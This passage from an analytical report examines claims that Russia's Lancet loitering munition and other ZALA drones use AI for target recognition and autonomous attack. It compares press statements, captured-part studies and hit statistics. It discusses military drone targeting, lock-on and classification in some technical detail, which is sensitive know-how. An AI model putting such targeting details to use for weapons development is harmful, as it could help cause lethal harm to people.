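By then, Ukrainians had taken apart a captured Lancet. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a study for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, Faragasso reviewed published images of downed Lancets and reports on their components. One of those reports, from March 2023, identified a Jetson TX2, a compact computer that the American company NVIDIA sells for AI work. Faragasso also lists a Swiss satellite navigation module with protection against jamming, and an electric motor from a Czech company that supplies model-aircraft hobbyists. In some images, tape covered the motor's logo. The only Russian component he could identify was the battery.

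The Jetson makes Defense Express's explanation more plausible. If Lancets carried such a computer seven months before the Toretsk strike, ZALA could have added a better tracker without redesigning the drone.

But the same computer can compress video, stabilise a picture, follow a patch of pixels or run a neural network, and investigators can't tell from a photograph of the board which of these it was doing. Faragasso notes that another Russian company, Albatross, uses a Jetson module in its M5 reconnaissance drone. To find out what the Lancet's computer was doing, investigators would need to read the software from the drone's memory. A trained network with a list of vehicle types would be good evidence that the Lancet classifies vehicles. To show that it selects its own targets, they would also have to find code that passes the network's results to the autopilot and starts an attack without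 an operator's command.

His wording varies on this point. Among his key findings, he writes that the Jetson lets the Lancet "autonomously seek and track specific objects", singly or as part of a group. In the body of the study, he writes only that the Lancet is "purported" to have AI capabilities and that Russian designers "can program" the module to identify potential targets and relay the information to a ground operator. The second, more cautious description fits the evidence better.

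The part about groups is based on a Forbes article of 18 July 2023 about a "swarming" version of the Lancet, published two days after the state broadcaster VGTRK reported on the drone's production. Faragasso cites both but does not quote ZALA or Zakharov on swarming or AI, so we can't tell from his study what the company claimed. He describes a four-tube launcher that can fire several of the new Izdeliye 53 drones in quick succession. Swarming in the stronger sense would require the drones to exchange information in flight, for example to avoid attacking the same howitzer, and the launcher is not evidence that they do. Faragasso found no evidence that Russia had used Izdeliye 53 in combat.

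The stronger version of the claim spread anyway, much as it had with the KUB. OECD's *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict*, an entry labelled "AI generated" in a public database of AI incidents, classifies Lancet strikes as an AI incident because the drone uses AI "to recognize and autonomously attack targets".

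## 2025 and 2026: ZALA presents AI as a feature of the Lancet

In February 2025, ZALA showed an improved Lancet-E at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, where Kalashnikov had launched the KUB six years earlier without mentioning AI. The Lancet-E is an export package of two loitering munitions and a Z-16E reconnaissance drone. Novichkov (2025) reported in *IDEX 2025* that "AI elements" in the munitions automatically search for and identify priority targets.

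This claim covers detection and classification by the weapon itself, but the wording is Novichkov's, and he doesn't attribute it to anyone at ZALA. He also wrote that the system "provides recognition of military and civilian targets". He may have meant that it can tell the two apart, which would be the most important claim about the Lancet that year, or only that it recognises objects of both kinds.

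Nine months later, at the Dubai Airshow, ZALA (2025) presented machine vision that detects, identifies and tracks targets as a "key innovation" of the Z-16E reconnaissance drone. For the munitions, it listed longer ranges and a choice of warheads. In April 2026, a representative of Rosoboronexport, the Russian state arms exporter, likewise told Mandal that the Z-16E had AI-based detection and tracking and that the munitions had thermal imaging. Sellers rarely stop mentioning AI in a weapon that has it, so Novichkov may have mistakenly attributed the reconnaissance drone's software to the munitions.

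In August 2025, ZALA's press service announced that the Lancet's targeting was now "fully automatic", according to www1.ru (2025). It was describing target lock, in which the operator points to an object and the Lancet holds it, even if it is moving fast. ZALA thus called the targeting fully automatic even though a person had chosen the target, which is a reason to be careful with the word "autonomous" in its later statements.

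### IRRA, from pipelines to the Lancet

The earliest dated report to name IRRA seems to be a www1.ru article about pipeline inspection from 5 October 2025. According to ZALA's *Onboard AI for the Fuel and Energy Complex*, the system runs on the civilian T-16 and T-20 drones, analyses video and thermal images in flight, marks faults at oil and gas sites and sends the results to the ground. ZALA doesn't say what IRRA stands for in these descriptions. Its Russian phrase for the military version, roughly "intelligent system for guidance and target recognition", could account for the I and one R, but this is a guess.

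ZALA appears to have published only one performance figure for IRRA, and it is for the civilian version. ZALA writes that in testing "over 70% events are recorded in real time". In December 2025, www1.ru reported the same figure as the share of significant events that the system records and identifies during the flight.

If 100 leaks and fires occurred along a pipeline, IRRA would flag at least 70 of them while the drone was in the air. Someone might find the rest on the recording after landing, or nobody might, so the figure could reflect either delayed detection or missed events. It also doesn't account for false alarms, so software that flagged everything along the route would catch all 100.

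ZALA also uses the name IRRA for a military system. ZALA's undated *Intelligence reconnaissance* describes IRRA on Z-16s near Kherson as instantly identifying "priority targets", such as a firing gun or a camouflaged position, and passing the data to strike units. The two versions may share a computer and much of their code, but a network trained to recognise leaks needs different training images to recognise howitzers. The 70% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how well the military version works at the front.

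By 17 May 2026, IRRA was also on the Lancet. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"* (2026) describes a neural network that recognises target types by appearance and steers the munition to the target's most vulnerable points. This goes beyond the tracker in the 2023 video, because to aim at a tank's engine deck, the software has to identify the object as a tank and determine which way it is facing.

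The article also claims that the munition "independently finds, identifies, and attacks the target" without the operator in the final segment of flight. It lists ZALA as its source but doesn't present the sentence as a quotation. "Finds" has a fairly modest technical meaning here. When a Z-16 spots a truck and sends its coordinates, the Lancet arrives with a different camera and at a different angle, so a person or software must pick out the same truck in the new picture. Software could do this without choosing a target in any wider sense. It could also pick the wrong truck, for instance if two similar ones are parked 30 m apart.

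www1.ru based its article on footage of 13 destroyed targets around Pokrovsk and Dobropillia. Six of them were pickups, trucks or a minivan, all types that civilians drive too. Even perfect classification by type would not have settled whether these were military vehicles. The article says that the pickups were carrying personnel, which is something a person would probably have had to judge from the video.

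### The Z-16 as a "first"

In April 2026, www1.ru relayed ZALA's announcement that the Z-16 had become the first of its reconnaissance aircraft with onboard machine vision. The electronics detect objects, including camouflaged equipment, mark them and send the result to the ground station, so people can decide faster.

"First" is wrong if it covers all ZALA drones. ZALA Aero had advertised onboard recognition with AIVI in 2019, and Janes reported it on the 421-16E5G in 2021. ZALA had also announced machine vision for the export Z-16E in Dubai five months earlier. But AIVI was a separate set of cameras, and the 421-16E5G was a large aircraft with a hybrid engine, so the Z-16 could still be the first of the smaller drones that the army flies every day. If so, Russian crews probably spent the first years of the war finding the Lancet's targets by eye, despite ZALA's earlier claims.

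ZALA also advertises the Z-20, a reconnaissance drone that can use the Z-16's ground equipment. It lists onboard AI with a "priority target selection mode" among the drone's features. Because the Z-20 is used for reconnaissance, the mode presumably ranks objects for a person or another weapon, although its name suggests autonomous target selection.

Evasion is the only action the Z-16 takes without human approval. When its camera detects an enemy interceptor drone, the system triggers an evasive manoeuvre. A false alarm causes only an unnecessary turn, so ZALA can accept many more errors than it could in a system that attacks.

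### June 2026: confirmation first, then the lock

ZALA gave its most precise description of the Lancet's AI to TASS in June 2026, at the Fleet-2026 naval show. According to the quotation in Lenta.ru, the system marks potential targets and, "after operator confirmation", autonomously locks on to the target and follows it. The munition can still complete the attack if communications fail. Because an operator approves the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition.

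Lenta.ru's headline said the Lancet can finish an attack "even without human participation", though its article included the confirmation. Balakirev, writing for the state news outlet Vesti, left the confirmation out and put "without human participation" inside the company's quotation. Lenta.ru's version of the quotation doesn't contain those words. Both outlets cite TASS, so either they took different sentences from the agency or one of them mixed its own paraphrase with ZALA's words. A reader of Vesti alone could reasonably conclude that a jammed Lancet searches for a target.

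ZALA did not explain what the Lancet does if it loses its lock on the target after losing the link to its operator. The company gives the larger export munition a speed of 95 km/h, so the last 500 m take 19 seconds, and not much can change in that time. But if jamming cuts the link 5 km from the target, the Lancet flies on for more than three minutes while nobody can call it off. The confirmed vehicle may drive behind a row of trees, and when a vehicle comes out, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. The Lancet could fly to the last known position, abandon the attack, or search for something similar, and only searching would let it select a new target.

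Russian accounts of strikes that summer mostly match the procedure ZALA described. On 9 June, Zvezda (2026), the Defence Ministry's television channel, reported that an operator in the Kharkiv region had found an armoured vehicle, followed it, and used an AI system to lock on. The ministry put the vehicle's speed at more than 130 km/h, which is doubtful. A Lancet cruising at 95 km/h could not have kept up with it, though the operator might have watched it from a distance.

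In July, ZALA credited IRRA with helping crews hit two howitzers under dense vegetation, but Z-16 operators had identified the guns. The same Telegram channel carried a ministry text in which the Lancet waits for a command and the operator sees the target on screen until impact. ZALA's *Russian Defense Ministry* calls the guidance "semiautomatic" and describes strikes on "confirmed targets". These sources praise the Lancet and have no obvious reason to play down its AI, which makes their repeated mentions of operators more credible.

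A more ambitious account came at the end of August from the Telegram channel Военная хроника ("War Chronicle"), not from the company. After looking at footage of a Lancet strike, the channel suggested that the drone collects several parameters of an object and then classifies it as suitable for attack. It described this as an inference from the detection range and "indirect signs". Lenta.ru opened its story by stating as fact that Lancets can collect a target's parameters automatically. Marks on a video can show that the software measures something, but not whether the result starts the attack or only changes the colour of a box on the operator's screen.

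### October 2026: does Shevchuk drop the confirmation?

At the Centre-2026 exercise, Vadim Shevchuk said in a remark published in Российская газета that the operator sets a task, whereas in the June statement the operator confirms a marked object. The difference may be only one of phrasing, but Shevchuk mentions classification just before the autonomous strike, which is a reason to take it seriously. If the operator had already picked out one vehicle, the aircraft would not need to work out whether it was armoured. Classification is much more useful for an order such as "attack armour in this area".

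It would also have some use after confirmation, since IRRA supposedly aims at a vehicle's weak points, which depend on the vehicle's type. Shevchuk also spoke about "the apparatus" without naming the Lancet, in an answer mainly about navigating without satellites.

ZALA has published one other claim that fits the stronger reading. On its home page, it describes Izdeliye 53, the newer munition that Russian channels linked to the 2023 video, as able to detect a target independently "according to predetermined parameters". In this description, a person sets the parameters before the flight and the weapon finds an object that matches them. ZALA doesn't say that the weapon attacks without further approval.

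Shevchuk was probably describing a mode in which nobody confirms the particular vehicle. His remark is weak evidence that the Lancet has such a mode, because it was a single spoken comment about an unnamed aircraft, while the June statement names the Lancet and lists the steps in order. He also did not say that anyone had used the mode in combat.

Shevchuk's clearest claim of autonomy was about a different product, an air-defence drone that ZALA showed. Radar stations detect and classify an approaching aircraft, and the drone can then lock on, follow it and hit it autonomously. Shevchuk imagined a container of these drones at a civilian site, defending the airspace without human help. This would come close to autonomous target selection, although the radar does the recognising and the targets are other drones. The system could still make mistakes, but there are fewer civilian objects to hit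 in the sky over a refinery than on a road.

Shevchuk also said that ZALA trains its AI constantly on material that arrives from the front every day, and that each new drone will be a little smarter than the last. This is more believable than the earlier claim that AIVI "continuously learns", because it describes engineers retraining a network between versions.

Somebody has to label the daily material, though, and a crew that mistakes a decoy for a howitzer will supply a wrong label along with the video. Front-line footage also contains few civilian vehicles, so the network has few examples for learning to reject them. If ZALA really does update the software every few weeks, an outside test of one captured Lancet would apply only to the version on that drone.

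### Arsenal and the Kub-10ME

ZALA announced Arsenal in November 2026. Lenta.ru reported that the platform searches for, classifies and tracks objects, and that it calculates the speed, size, direction and distance of moving objects and shows them on a screen.

A camera measures only the angle that a vehicle takes up, so the software needs the distance to estimate the vehicle's length, which is roughly the angle (in radians) multiplied by the distance. In an illustrative case, a drone 1,000 m above the ground looks down at 30 degrees, so the object in the middle of its picture is 2,000 m away. A vehicle there that spans 0.0035 radians would be 7 m long. If the ground there is actually 100 m higher than the drone's map shows, the true distance is 1,800 m and the vehicle is 6.3 m long. With a 10% error, the software could still tell a tank from a car, but the size estimate would be less help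 in telling one armoured vehicle from another.

The screen suggests that a person is still watching, whereas Lenta.ru wrote in its headline that ZALA's drones "will strike" targets without satellite navigation. However, the sentence Lenta.ru quotes from ZALA is about a drone working out its own position. ZALA says Arsenal is compatible with all its drones, which would include the Lancet, but that doesn't show that Arsenal is installed on them. ZALA also hasn't made clear whether Arsenal replaces IRRA or runs it.

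In August 2026, Kalashnikov claimed an AI-supported homing seeker for its own Kub-10ME, which is not a ZALA product. A homing seeker guides a weapon to a target, so the claim implies only that the munition can lock onto one. According to Rozouvan, Kalashnikov also claims a range of more than 100 km and a warhead of around 10 kg. Kalashnikov pairs the munition with its own reconnaissance drone, the Skat 350M, and Rozouvan found it unclear whether the Kub-10ME needs the Skat to relay its signals at that range.

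### What outsiders have been able to check

There is little independent evidence about IRRA. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that Russian drones with machine vision "cannot independently distinguish targets", almost a year before www1.ru reported IRRA on the Lancet. That judgement is good evidence against reading autonomous target selection into the IDEX announcement, but it can't rule out a later change. Mandal saw an upgraded munition on a stand in Kuala Lumpur, but her information about its software comes from the exporter.

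The studies of captured parts are older still. Faragasso identified the NVIDIA computer, and NACP reported in February 2024 that a foreign-made camera helps the Lancet track its target. Neither examined software called IRRA.

Russian operators also know how the system works in practice. The relay that the operator Kettle described to Mironov in August 2026 suggests that crews still prefer to keep control all the way to the target when they can. A serviceman with the call sign Gurya, whom ZALA quoted in July, also described a lock when he said that the chances of missing are very low because the AI "locks onto the target and goes directly toward it".

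ZALA also wrote in the post that almost every Lancet hits its target, but its earlier figures suggest a lower rate. At IDEX, Novichkov saw company statistics that listed 3,000 targets hit from July 2022 to February 2025, including 353 tanks. The Ukrainian Air Force had counted around 7,000 Lancets by November 2024. If those were all launches, about 43% hit a target.

By the end of 2025, according to Российская газета, Lancets had destroyed more than 5,000 pieces of heavy equipment. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier total, which counts every kind of target that a Lancet hit. Even if it were, the implied rise from just under 100 hits a month to about 200 could be because Russia launched more Lancets in 2025. To show that AI caused the increase, ZALA would have to publish the number of launches and misses with and without it.
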